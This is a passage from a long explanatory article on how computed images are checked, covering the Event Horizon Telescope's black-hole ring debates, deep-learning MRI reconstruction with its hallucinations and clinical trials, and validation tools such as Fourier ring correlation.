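The collaboration replied in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data* that the ring appears under a broad range of assumptions, including different field widths, and that these data cannot show the large-scale jet. It also listed four independent analyses that recovered the ring. The 2019 tests support its claim about the jet. The simulated data included a jet with half of the total light, but none of the accepted settings recovered it because the array had no pairs of dishes at the intermediate distances needed to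 detect it.

The sidelobe argument is harder to dismiss. In *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A\** (2024), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino point out that two of the collaboration's programs produced a faint ring about 40 µas across even when the simulated object was two blobs. They also ran the collaboration's CLEAN script without the window that limits where it may place points, and no ring appeared. The window also mattered in the 2019 survey, where 29 of the 30 accepted CLEAN settings used one 60 to 80 µas wide and none used the widest, 100 µas.

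But eht-imaging used no such window and also produced a ring, though within a field of 128 µas. The single point that Miyoshi's team turned into a ring can't explain the real data, since a point has closure phases of zero. Their test shows that bad settings can produce a false ring, but not that the collaboration's settings did so.

### New observations of M87*

The best way to test whether the ring came from the point spread function was to observe with a different one. The EHT did this in 2018, when it observed M87* again with an improved array. MPIfR's *New EHT observations of M87 reveal persistent black hole shadow* (2024), a release from a German radio astronomy institute that took part, describes another ring that is brightest in the south. The researchers used newer imaging programs alongside the three from 2019. A ring that came from the sidelobes should have changed when the sidelobes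 did, so the 2018 result is stronger evidence that the ring is real than any further analysis of the 2017 data would be.

The EHT's images of other galaxies also suggest that the software doesn't turn sidelobes into rings. If it did, it would probably do so for many sources, but several of these images show jets. One is of Centaurus A, which the array observed during the same 2017 campaign. According to *Conditional Image Diffusion with Interferometric Closure Invariants* (2026), the researchers who first imaged this galaxy with the EHT also found a faint second jet pointing the other way. They simulated observations of the galaxy without that jet, and the software didn't produce one. The 2026 paper also images Centaurus A and the quasar 3C 279 independently, using a neural network that works from closure quantities.

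By 2021 the array had more pairs of dishes at intermediate distances, which made it possible to look for the missing jet. *Probing jet base emission of M87\* with the 2021 Event Horizon Telescope* (2025) reports a plausible patch of light southwest of the ring, fainter than 0.1 jansky. Its position matches the southern edge of the jet at longer wavelengths. The closure phases rule out brighter patches 100 to 300 µas to the northeast or southeast. The jet was therefore probably too faint and too spread out for the 2017 array to detect. This weakens the first objection by Miyoshi's team, although the patch is only the simplest explanation of some closure phases, not a clear image of a jet.

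Radio waves from the ring are also polarized, meaning their electric fields oscillate mostly in one direction, which helps astronomers trace the magnetic field. The first polarized images of M87* indicated a strong, orderly magnetic field near the black hole. *Polarization Signatures of Magnetic Reconnection Bubbles near Black Holes* (2026) notes that the polarization pattern changed considerably between 2017, 2018 and 2021, while the ring persisted. This makes sense if the black hole's mass sets the size of the ring and the moving gas sets the polarization. In *Horizon-scale variability of M87* from 2017--2021 EHT observations* (2025), two separate calibration programs produced very similar images for 2021 after the researchers corrected for a fault in one telescope's data. But the remaining errors were too large for a reliable map of circular polarization, in which the direction of the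 electric field rotates.

Astronomers in Shanghai and abroad have also combined 2018 observations at 1.3 and 3.5 millimeters to map how the brightness around M87* changes with frequency, according to *The first black hole humans "saw" now has a spectral index image* (Hu and Zhang, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency. Close to the center, the source is brighter at the higher frequency, a sign that the hot gas absorbs some of its own radio waves. The trend reverses about 30 µas from the center, roughly where the 3.5-millimeter ring lies.

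The latest independent check, *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (Lai and Thyagarajan, 2026), appeared in November 2026. It reports a ring of 42.2 ± 1.5 µas and, under standard assumptions, a mass of 6.5 ± 0.5 billion suns. The team, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, combined the telescope data in groups of three, according to Jspace News' *CSIRO team says it reproduced the 2019 M87 black hole ring* (2026). Its analysis is independent of the original software, but Thyagarajan also co-authored one of the four earlier reanalyses.

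Still images a year or more apart can't show how the gas moves. *Ring Asymmetry and Spin in M87\** (2026) reports that ALMA, the large array in Chile that the EHT relies on, approved a time-lapse campaign for 2026. *Ring Position Angles and Spin in M87\* and Sgr A\** (2026) gives the planned interval as about three and a half days. Together with other observations, the campaign could bring the number of independent snapshots to 12 by the end of the decade and halve the uncertainty in the ring's average lopsidedness. This would help researchers measure the black hole's spin, which partly determines the lopsidedness.

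### A harder case: Sagittarius A*

Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, has a mass of about 4 million suns and can change its appearance within tens of minutes. One EHT observation takes about 12 hours, so the data mix measurements of many different pictures. The image the collaboration published in 2022 shows a thick ring. *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. VII. Polarization of the Ring* (2024) gives the ring's diameter as 51.8 ± 2.3 µas.

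Miyoshi and colleagues attribute this ring, too, to the uneven point spread function of the 2017 data. Japan's national observatory (NAOJ 2024) describes the team's own image as slightly stretched from east to west and brighter in the east. The team interprets it as a disk of gas whose eastern side is moving toward us.

In its *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A*, the collaboration objects that this analysis ignores changes in the source. It also criticizes starting self-calibration from a single point of light, which pulls the uncertain readings toward a compact source. Miyoshi's team had also calibrated some test data to a ring before showing that a ring came out. The collaboration regards that as a flaw in the team's own method, because the collaboration's programs don't work that way. These objections are serious, and the first is probably the most damaging.

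However, the case for a ring is weaker here than for M87*. The collaboration acknowledges that 2% of its acceptable images contain no ring. This doesn't mean the ring is 98% likely to be real, because the percentage depends on which settings the researchers chose to try.

Miyoshi's team has since moved partway toward the collaboration's position. In May 2026, Miyoshi, Kato and colleagues presented a poster at a symposium in Brno, *A Probable Image of the Black-Hole Shadow in Sgr A*, with an image they call "suggestive of a black hole shadow". They chose it from about a billion candidates because it fitted the closure phases best, and it fits them better than the collaboration's ring does. They still believe we see the disk nearly edge-on. They have also begun to model how the source changes, and note that gas near the black hole would complete more than 20 orbits during the observation.

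Closure phases are a sensible test because telescope errors don't affect them. But the best of a billion still images may fit well partly because it happens to match noise and the effects of the moving gas. A fairer comparison would test how well each candidate predicts observations that weren't used to choose it.

### Priors from simulated black holes

General regularizers know nothing about black holes, and some of them smooth away the steep changes in brightness that physicists expect near one. *Principal-component interferometric modeling*, or PRIMO, replaces them with patterns from simulations of hot, magnetized gas falling into a black hole. *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) sets out the method. The software analyzes a large library of simulated images and finds a set of basic patterns that can be added together to approximate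 them:

I = a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + aₙCₙ

The patterns C come from the simulations and stay fixed. Only the weights a come from the telescope data, so the software solves for a limited number of weights instead of thousands of pixel values. If the simulations are right, the measured stripe patterns can determine detail in the gaps between them.

*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) applies this to the 2017 data. The paper justifies the approach by noting that methods without such a prior had already found a ring. It was right to use those methods first, because PRIMO can't provide much independent evidence for a ring. Its patterns come entirely from simulated black holes, so it would have trouble producing a very different image. The image contained no negative brightness, which is mildly reassuring because nothing in the algorithm prevents it.

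A diffusion model is more flexible. It is a neural network trained to turn random noise, in small steps, into images like those in its training set. Researchers can steer these steps toward images that also fit the telescope data, and repeating the process gives a range of possible images. *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (2024) uses this method to vary the prior while keeping the rest of the imaging program the same. In 2019 the collaboration compared whole programs, which differ in many ways, so it was harder to tell which differences in the images came from the prior.

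*Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection* (2026) compares how well five priors suit the real data: two kinds of simulated black hole, general space images, human faces, and handwritten zeros. The M87* data were most probable under the more detailed black hole simulations. Including the zeros makes this result more informative because they are also rings. The test only ranks the five priors, but the paper also finds that the real data are statistically similar to data from the simulations, though the match could be better.

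*When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) tests for specific errors in the simulations and finds a likely one. The compact light around M87* differed from the simulations more than it normally would if the data had come from them. An overall test can miss a specific mismatch like this, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The ring's ellipticity, or how far it departs from a circle, was within the normal range, but this only weakly supports the simulations because the EHT data are not sensitive to ellipticity. An image that relies on this prior will tend to have the ellipticity of the simulations, whatever the true shape of M87*.

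## Learned MRI reconstruction: shorter scans and weaker magnets

The Event Horizon Telescope has gaps in its data because there are no dishes in some of the places it needs them. An MRI scanner can record a complete set of data, but the patient has to lie still for a long time. Skipping some of the measurements shortens the scan. Reconstruction methods are also easier to test in MRI than in radio astronomy, because researchers can record a complete scan, hide part of the data from the software, and compare the resulting image with the one made from all the data.

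### Saving time by skipping lines

An MRI scanner measures an image's stripe patterns line by line, and radiologists call the full table of measurements k-space. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) that the hardware can change its magnetic fields only so fast, which limits how quickly it can record each line. So the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer lines.

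If an image needs 320 lines and each takes half a second, the full scan lasts 160 seconds. Recording only 80 lines takes 40 seconds, a fourfold acceleration. But if the scanner records every fourth line and the software sets the other 240 to zero, the image folds over on itself. Each pixel becomes the average of four pixels that lie 80 rows apart, so the top of the head may appear overlaid on the jaw. Many different heads would give the same folded image, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as extra receiver coils, an assumption about what images look like, or a trained network.

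### Parallel imaging and compressed sensing

Parallel imaging uses several receiver coils placed around the body, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. A twofold acceleration folds pixels together in pairs. Suppose the true brightnesses of one pair are 10 and 4. Coil A picks up the first pixel at full strength and the second at half strength, so it reads 10 + 2 = 12. Coil B picks up the first at half strength and the second at full strength, so it reads 5 + 4 = 9. The only pixel values that fit both readings are 10 and 4.

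This works well only if the coils differ enough. In the example, the error in the first pixel is about 1.5 times the noise in one reading. If each coil picked up its weaker pixel at 90% instead of 50%, the error would be about seven times the noise. Fourfold acceleration needs at least four coils that pick up the folded pixels in clearly different proportions. One widely used data set has knee scans from 15 coils. At fourfold acceleration, these coils give 1,200 readings for every column of 320 pixels, but many of the readings nearly duplicate each other, so the real surplus is much smaller.

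*Compressed sensing* adds a prior. It assumes that the image is sparse, meaning that a few large numbers can describe it once the software has rewritten it in a suitable form. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, write the forward model for coil i as

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise

Sᵢ is the sensitivity of the coil at each pixel, F is the Fourier transform, and M keeps the recorded lines and drops the others. The software then looks for the image x that minimizes

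Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − M F Sᵢ x‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁

H is a wavelet transform, which represents the image as a set of coarse and fine contrasts, and ‖Hx‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. In most anatomical images, nearly all of these contrasts are close to zero.

One common algorithm alternates between two steps. The first moves the image toward the recorded data. The second shrinks every contrast by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 2, a contrast of 30 becomes 28 and one of 1.5 disappears. The algorithm works best when the scanner skips lines at irregular intervals, because the folding then spreads into a faint haze of small contrasts. The second step removes this haze, along with faint details of the real anatomy.

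### Unrolled networks

An unrolled network keeps the first step and replaces the second with a neural network. One round looks like this:

zₖ = xₖ − ηₖ Σᵢ Sᵢ* F⁻¹(M F Sᵢ xₖ − yᵢ)

xₖ₊₁ = zₖ − Nₖ(zₖ)

The first line is the data-consistency step. It predicts what each coil would have recorded from the current image xₖ, subtracts the actual readings, turns the result into a difference image, and corrects xₖ by a fraction ηₖ of that difference image. Sᵢ* is the coil sensitivity with its phase reversed, and it weights each coil's correction by how sensitive that coil is to each pixel. In the second line, the network Nₖ estimates the artifacts in zₖ, and the software subtracts them.

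With a single coil of uniform sensitivity, the first step changes only the recorded lines. If the current image predicts 8 where the reading was 10, and ηₖ is 0.5, the step moves the value to 9. A skipped line has no reading to compare with, so only the network can fill in a value. With several coils, the data also constrain the skipped lines, strongly for some patterns and weakly for others.

"Unrolled" means the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance and trains them all together, adjusting every ηₖ and every network until the final image matches the one from the full scan. Among the leading entries in a 2020 competition, one used 10 rounds and another 25, and their sizes ranged from 841,000 to 200 million adjustable numbers. In October 2026, the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's *Deep Generative and Hardward Accelerated MRI with Nikhil Deveshwar PhD* still called unrolled networks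 the state of the art.

### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenges

Training needs raw scanner data, which few research groups could collect. In November 2018, Facebook's AI laboratory and New York University (NYU) began publishing such data under the name fastMRI, and the next year they held a competition using knee scans. According to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020), the organizers first ranked the entries by structural similarity, then sent the best four in each track to radiologists. Many entries did well at fourfold acceleration, but at eightfold all of them began to miss abnormalities.

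Eight groups took part in the 2020 competition, which used brain scans. Muckley and colleagues gave the teams 6,405 scans for training and testing and held back 894 for the final evaluation. Six radiologists from several hospitals compared the three best entries in each track with the full scans in 18 cases, including tumors and strokes, and ranked the entries by how well they showed the abnormality.

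At fourfold acceleration, the three finalists scored 0.959 to 0.964 on structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and the radiologists had trouble telling some of the images apart. At eightfold, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.942 to 0.952, but several radiologists said they would accept none of the images.

Some images contained things that weren't in the patient. One fourfold reconstruction showed a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold one had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third had a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. In other cases, the network made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which is probably the worst mistake because the radiologist has no reason to look again.

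These images had high similarity scores because a false vessel covers very few pixels. But one team lost about 0.3 points for making the air around the head almost perfectly black, when the reference images had noise there. The index is still useful as a measure of general quality, since the entry with the highest score also got the best rank from the radiologists in 16 of the 18 cases. However, the organizers knew of no automatic way to detect hallucinations. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) considered an automatic search for them using fastMRI scans, but even the most similar pairs of recordings in the single-coil data didn't meet the search's conditions.

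A third track tested networks on data from GE and Philips machines after they had been trained on data from Siemens scanners. The GE machines scanned in much the same way as the others, but before saving the data they discarded some extra samples that the other two makes kept. This difference could lower a network's score by 0.1 to 0.4 unless its developers adjusted for it. One of the four types of scan also had a different contrast on the GE machines, which made the task harder.

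### Making the algorithms fail on purpose

A competition shows how networks do on typical scans. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, instead looked for the worst cases. Their first test searches for a tiny change r to the object that changes the reconstruction as much as possible:

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small

Here f is the network, y is the recorded data, and A is the forward model. The second test adds a small but clearly visible detail, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checks whether it still appears in the reconstruction. The third gives the network more data than it had in training, which should improve the image. They applied these tests to four MRI networks and two CT networks. A dash means they reported no result.

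| Network | Tiny change to the input | Small added detail | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe artifacts | Kept | Better image |
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Severe artifacts | Kept | Cannot accept more |
| MRI-VN | Severe artifacts | Partly blurred | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderate instability | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | Lost | Worse image |

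Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its failure with letters is unsurprising. Deep MRI was trained on cardiac scans but preserved symbols it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorized hearts. Yet a change too small to see in the original image could ruin its output. The smallest changes were the most worrying because they produced artifacts that a doctor might mistake for anatomy, while larger changes produced images that anyone would reject.

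Antun and colleagues ran compressed sensing on the same altered data, and the changes hardly affected it. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable methods. But the comparison wasn't fair, because they had designed each change to fool a particular network, not compressed sensing.

Darestani and colleagues therefore searched for the worst changes separately for each of four methods, using 10 knee images at fourfold acceleration. The methods were compressed sensing, two trained networks, and a network that fits itself to a single scan without training. All four were vulnerable. Changes designed to defeat compressed sensing badly damaged its images but only mildly affected those from U-Net, one of the trained networks. They also cite *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which found a trained network more robust than an older method that favors flat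 regions with sharp borders. Neither result proves that networks are safer, because the search can miss the worst change for one method and find it for another.

It's also unclear how much these worst cases matter in a hospital. Random noise is very unlikely to take the form that a search has found, although a faulty coil or a moving patient can cause errors that are far from random. Darestani and colleagues ran two more realistic tests. In the first, methods tuned on one set of knee scans all lost a similar amount of accuracy when applied to knee scans from Stanford. Even compressed sensing lost accuracy, because the best value of λ depends on the data. In the second, the trained networks recovered small abnormalities in real scans better than compressed sensing did.

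So the older methods are not a safe fallback. But compressed sensing's prior contains no anatomy, which is an advantage these tests don't measure. When compressed sensing fails, it tends to blur or smear the image, whereas a network trained on brains can produce a convincing vessel that isn't there.

### Training on data that someone has already processed

Some networks look good because they were tested on data made from images that other software had already processed, which made the test too easy. Many public MRI databases contain these finished images rather than raw scanner data. A researcher can apply a Fourier transform to a finished image, treat the result as if it were k-space, delete some lines, and see how well a network restores them.

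*Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) examines two kinds of processing, zero-padding by commercial scanners and JPEG compression. Scanners often enlarge an image by adding lines of zeros around the recorded lines. Suppose a scanner recorded 160 lines and added 160 lines of zeros. A researcher who keeps 80 of the 320 lines believes the acceleration is fourfold. But if all 80 come from the middle half of the table, where the recorded data are, the network gets half of the recorded lines and the true acceleration is only twofold. JPEG compression also makes the test easier, because it discards fine detail that the network would otherwise have had to recover.

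The researchers demonstrated the problem by processing raw data themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed. Compressed sensing, an older learning method called dictionary learning, and deep learning all gave overly optimistic results on the processed data. The fault therefore lies in the data and affects any algorithm tuned or tested on them.

Raw data can have a similar problem. Many routine scans already skip lines, and parallel imaging fills them in before anyone saves the file. A network trained on such files learns to reproduce the output of parallel imaging, including its errors, and scores well for doing so. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) derives an upper limit on the reconstruction error that depends on which lines the scanner skipped.

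Researchers will still be tempted to use processed images, because raw data remain scarce. In the October 2026 talk at UCSF, Nikhil Deveshwar said that fastMRI covers a limited range of body parts, diseases, scanners and patients. Hospital archives are far more varied, but they store only the brightness of each pixel, not its phase. Deveshwar's solution is to use a generative model to produce several plausible phases for each archived image. This may well lead to better networks, but testing them fairly still requires raw data from complete scans.

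### Studies with patients

The best evidence comes from studies in which radiologists make diagnoses from the images. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T* (2020), Recht, Zbontar and colleagues removed enough data from 108 patients' scans to imitate a 3.49-fold acceleration. Six radiologists looked for damage inside the knee in both the normal and the accelerated images. The researchers estimated that replacing one kind of image with the other would lead to a different opinion at most 4% of the time for any feature. All six radiologists thought the accelerated images looked better.

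The new scan would be only 1.88 times as fast as the hospital's normal scan, not 3.49 times, because the normal scan already used twofold parallel imaging. Removing data after a scan also doesn't reproduce everything that happens in a shorter one. For example, the signal fades while the scanner records a group of lines, so recording fewer lines can change the contrast.

Patricia Johnson and colleagues, also at NYU, addressed the second problem by running scans that were actually shorter (HealthDay News, 2023). Each of 170 patients had a conventional scan and then an accelerated one on the same visit. In *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), six radiologists found the two equivalent for detecting tears and damage to bone or cartilage, and the accelerated scan took nearly half the time. This is strong evidence that hospitals can replace the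 conventional scan with the accelerated one. It doesn't show how often either scan is right, because the researchers compared the accelerated images with conventional ones, not with what surgeons found in the knee.

A study of prostate cancer did have an independent check. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) trained an unrolled network on scans from NYU and tested it on 120 patients in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Biopsies had confirmed significant cancer in 25 of them. Eight experienced radiologists gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The accuracy figures below are the chance that a patient with cancer gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

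| | Normal scan | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan time (minutes) | 3:18–8:40 | 1:06–2:53 | 0:33–1:27 |
| Accuracy, accelerated scan alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, with a second, unaccelerated scan | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Perceived quality (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The radiologists thought the accelerated images looked at least as good as the normal ones, but they seem to have been slightly worse at finding cancer with them. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study with only 25 cancers can easily miss a real effect. The confidence interval for the sixfold scan ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, which would matter a great deal. The radiologists also agreed with each other less when they used the accelerated scan alone. The study doesn't show whether sixfold acceleration is safe.

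The normal scan made three recordings and averaged them. The threefold acceleration kept one of the three and skipped no extra lines, so the network mainly had to remove noise, which was about 1.7 times as strong. Only the sixfold acceleration skipped more lines. The normal scan already used twofold parallel imaging, so about half the lines in the "complete" reference images were calculated. The biopsies make this less of a problem than it would be in a study that measured only image quality.

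Other recent studies are smaller. *Deep learning reconstruction for accelerated 3-D magnetic resonance cholangiopancreatography* compared two scans of the bile ducts in 30 patients. The average scan time fell from 10 minutes 30 seconds to just under 4 minutes, and the three readers saw fewer artifacts. AuntMinnieEurope describes a study that found excellent image quality in joints and the prostate, but artifacts made some images of the spinal cord useless for diagnosis, so the spine evidently needs its own tests. NYU researchers have also organized a larger study across several hospitals and makes of scanner. It had reached the analysis stage when AuntMinnie reported on it in *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice*.

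### What regulators have cleared

Hospitals are adopting learned reconstruction without waiting for larger trials. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) describes commercial products as rapidly entering routine practice, often combined with parallel imaging or compressed sensing. Some products let the hospital choose how strongly the software removes noise, and the right setting can depend on the body part and the type of scan.

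Deep Resolve, from Siemens, is one of the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared it with conventional scans of the head, neck and spine in 26 patients. Four radiologists rated 113 pairs of images without knowing which method had produced each image. The Deep Resolve scans took half as long and looked as good. But the radiologists rated image quality, and in the prostate study accuracy appeared to fall even though image quality did not.

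To get FDA clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which it can often do with test objects and sample images. It doesn't normally need a trial showing that doctors find as many tumors. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time the company spends answering questions. The patients in the Deep Resolve study had their scans in October and November 2023, so a cleared product that runs on scanners hospitals already own was in use less than five years after the first fastMRI data appeared.

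### A whole-body scanner with a weak magnet

Shorter scans let a hospital get more use from its MRI scanner, but many places have no scanner. Africa has 0.7 per million people, compared with 40 in the United States. *Whole-body Magnetic Resonance Imaging at 0.05 Tesla* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner the team built with a permanent magnet one-sixtieth as strong as the magnet in a standard 3-tesla machine. It runs from an ordinary wall socket, draws less than 1,800 watts, and doesn't need a shielded room. The team estimates that the materials would cost about $22,000 per scanner if it were made in quantity, though a hospital would pay more.

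At low fields, the signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as the field strength to the power of 7/4, so a field 60 times weaker reduces the ratio by a factor of about 1,300. Making up the difference by repeating the scan would take about 1.7 million repetitions. The researchers recovered part of the lost signal by imaging larger blocks of tissue. A cube 3 millimeters wide gives 27 times as much signal as a 1-millimeter cube, but the image is coarser.

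They used neural networks for two different jobs. The first was to remove radio interference, which a shielded room would normally keep out. Ten small coils around the scanner and inside its electronics pick up the interference, and a network learns how it leaks into the main signal. Training takes about three minutes for each type of scan. Without this step, interference completely hid the anatomy. The coils provide extra measurements from the same scan, so the network relies little on guesswork.

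The second job was to sharpen the images, and here the network does have to fill in detail the scanner didn't measure. Zhao and colleagues took high-quality scans from standard machines, degraded them to look like low-field ones, and trained a separate network for each body part and type of contrast to reverse the damage. The brain network turned blocks 3 millimeters wide into blocks 1 millimeter wide, so each measured block became 27 smaller ones. Most of the difference among those 27 comes from what the network learned from scans of other people's brains.

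A 3-tesla scan of the same volunteer confirmed many of the fine structures in the sharpened image, but it also showed that some of the folds near the edge of the brain were hallucinations. The researchers acknowledge this and expect the problem to get worse as the input gets noisier.

All 30 people they scanned were healthy. The tests with tumors and other lesions used simulated data, so the study didn't measure how often the scanner would miss a real one. Andrew Webb, who also builds low-field scanners, was impressed by the images but told Medical Brief that the true test would be subtle disease. Wu, who led the team that built the scanner, and Feng agree in *Reinventing magnetic resonance imaging for accessible healthcare* (2024) that the clinical value still needs study.

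The unsharpened images already show the main organs, the spine and the large blood vessels. Earlier low-field scanners built only for the head have helped doctors assess strokes, bleeding and brain tumors. In a clinic with no other scanner, the new machine could be very useful for assessing a large bleed, even if nobody trusts the sharpened images. But the sharpening network may replace a small tumor with healthy tissue like that in its training images. Zhao and colleagues propose scanning the same patients at low and high field to find out how often this happens.

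## Checking a computed image when the truth is unknown

Most researchers don't have a better instrument to check a computed image against, since they would probably have used it to take the image if they did. They rely on other checks, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the recorded data | A wrong forward model, a moving sample | Anything in the null space |
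| Simulated objects | Mistakes in the algorithm | Physics that the simulation leaves out |
| Held-out data | An image that fits the noise | Details that no reading of that kind records |
| Agreement between two halves of the data | Random noise | Errors common to both halves |
| Independent algorithms | The effect of one program's prior and settings | Faults in the data, shared assumptions |
| A known test sample | Errors anywhere between sample and image | Problems that only the real sample has |
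| A different instrument | Most errors of the first instrument | Damage or changes to the sample itself |

### What a good fit rules out

An image fits the data if the forward model uses it to predict the recorded values to within the noise. Suppose the noise is never larger than ε. The true object also fits to within ε, so its predictions and the image's can differ by at most 2ε. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* uses this argument to show that a method that always fits the data can invent only details that have almost no effect on the data.

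The more weakly the instrument transmits a detail, the larger the error in it can be while the image still fits the data. If the noise is at most 1, a stripe pattern that the instrument passes in full can be wrong by no more than 2. A pattern passed at 1% can be wrong by 200, and one in the null space, which the instrument doesn't record at all, can be wrong by any amount. A good fit is therefore strong evidence for well-recorded features but no evidence about the null space, where everything comes from the prior.

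A fit can also be too good. Software with as many adjustable values as readings can usually reproduce the readings exactly, including their noise.

### Simulations that are too easy

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true object and can compare the reconstruction with it. But the test is too easy if the researcher uses the same forward model to generate the data and to reconstruct the image, a mistake mathematicians call an inverse crime.

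Suppose the software assumes that a lens passes 1% of a fine stripe pattern, but the real lens passes 2%. A real pattern of strength 100 reaches the detector with strength 2, and the software multiplies it by 100 and reports 200. In a simulation that also assumes 1%, the pattern reaches the detector with strength 1 and the software reports the correct value of 100, so the simulation doesn't reveal that the software doubles the strength of the real pattern.

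A better simulation uses more detailed physics than the reconstruction does and adds realistic faults. The Event Horizon Telescope's tests, for example, added random errors at each telescope. Even such a simulation contains only the objects and faults that somebody thought to include.

### Predicting data that the software hasn't seen

Another way to test an image is to withhold some readings from the software and see whether the image predicts them. An image that has fitted the noise will predict them badly, because the noise in the withheld readings is different.

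Comparing the image's predictions with new readings doesn't detect errors in the null space if the new readings are of the same kind as the old ones. In the three-pixel example, the algorithm returned (2, 3, 4) when the true scene was (5, 0, 7). Another reading of the sum of the first two pixels would be 5, as predicted. A reading of the sum of all three would be 12 instead of the predicted 9, which would reveal the error.

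In an accelerated MRI scan, only the lines that the scanner skipped could reveal such an error. A hospital could record a few of these lines, withhold them from the network, and compare them with the network's predictions. If each line takes half a second, ten extra lines would add 5 seconds to a 40-second scan. A small false vessel could still easily pass this test, because it changes each line very little.

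### Comparing two halves of the data

Researchers can also split the data in two, compute an image from each half, and see how well the images agree. For 3D images, *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* describes using half of the viewing directions for each. Broad features usually agree and fine ones don't, so the comparison treats each stripe spacing separately:

FRC(k) = Σ U(s) V*(s) / √(Σ|U(s)|² · Σ|V(s)|²)

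U and V are the Fourier transforms of the two images, and V* is V with the sign of its phase reversed. Each sum runs over all stripe patterns s, in any direction, that have about k stripes per unit of length. These patterns form a ring in the Fourier transform of a flat image and a shell in that of a 3D image, which is why the measures are called Fourier ring correlation (FRC) and Fourier shell correlation (FSC). The result is 1 if the two images agree perfectly at that spacing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

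If each half contains signal with power S and independent noise with power N, the correlation is about S/(S + N). It normally falls as the stripes get finer, and researchers define the resolution as the stripe spacing at which it drops below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, signal and noise are equally strong in each half. At the more lenient threshold of 0.143, or about 1/7, the noise has six times the power of the signal. Combining the halves reduces the noise to three times the signal power, which gives the combined image a correlation of √(1/(1 + 3)), or 0.5, with a noise-free one. According to *Deep generative modeling for volume reconstruction in cryo-electron microscopy*, researchers chose 0.143 to match the standard in X-ray crystallography.

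The X-ray study of brain tissue used two other thresholds. It required a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4 in the full data for 3D images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between the halves. It required a ratio of 0.5 in each image for pairs of flat images, or a correlation of 0.33. The same curve can therefore give different resolutions, depending on the threshold.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for chance. With only 49 independent numbers in a ring, two images of pure noise typically have a correlation of about 1/√49, which is already 0.143. *Model-building strategies for low-resolution X-ray crystallographic data* reports the argument that a threshold curve is more representative than one fixed value. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* recommends showing the whole correlation curve and giving the resolution to no more than one decimal place (2.7 Å, not 2.67 Å).

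### When both halves are wrong in the same way

Fourier ring correlation measures whether a result is repeatable, and a repeatable result can be wrong. If both halves of the data produce the same error, the correlation becomes (S + B)/(S + B + N), where S, B and N are the powers of the signal, the shared error and the noise. This equals 0.5 when there is no signal and the error is as strong as the noise. A program that ignored its data and always returned the same picture of a brain would score 1 at every spacing. A neural network that draws the same false vessel from each half of the data also raises the correlation.

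Even routine processing can cause this. Researchers often mask out everything around a molecule. If they apply the same sharp-edged mask to both halves, both images contain the same edge, which raises the correlation at fine spacings.

*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) describes a test for such errors. The researcher replaces the fine detail in the raw images with noise and repeats the whole analysis. Any correlation that remains at those fine spacings must come from the processing. If the correlation was 0.4 with the original images and 0.2 with the altered ones, the corrected value is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25. The test can't detect a shared error in the coarse detail, because it leaves that detail in place. According to the paper, researchers were reluctant to use the two main safeguards against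 this problem because these gave less impressive resolutions.

### Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, is especially vulnerable to shared errors. Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam. Each copy is barely visible above the noise, so software finds the copies, lines them up and averages them. It often does this by comparing the data with a template, an image of what the protein probably looks like.

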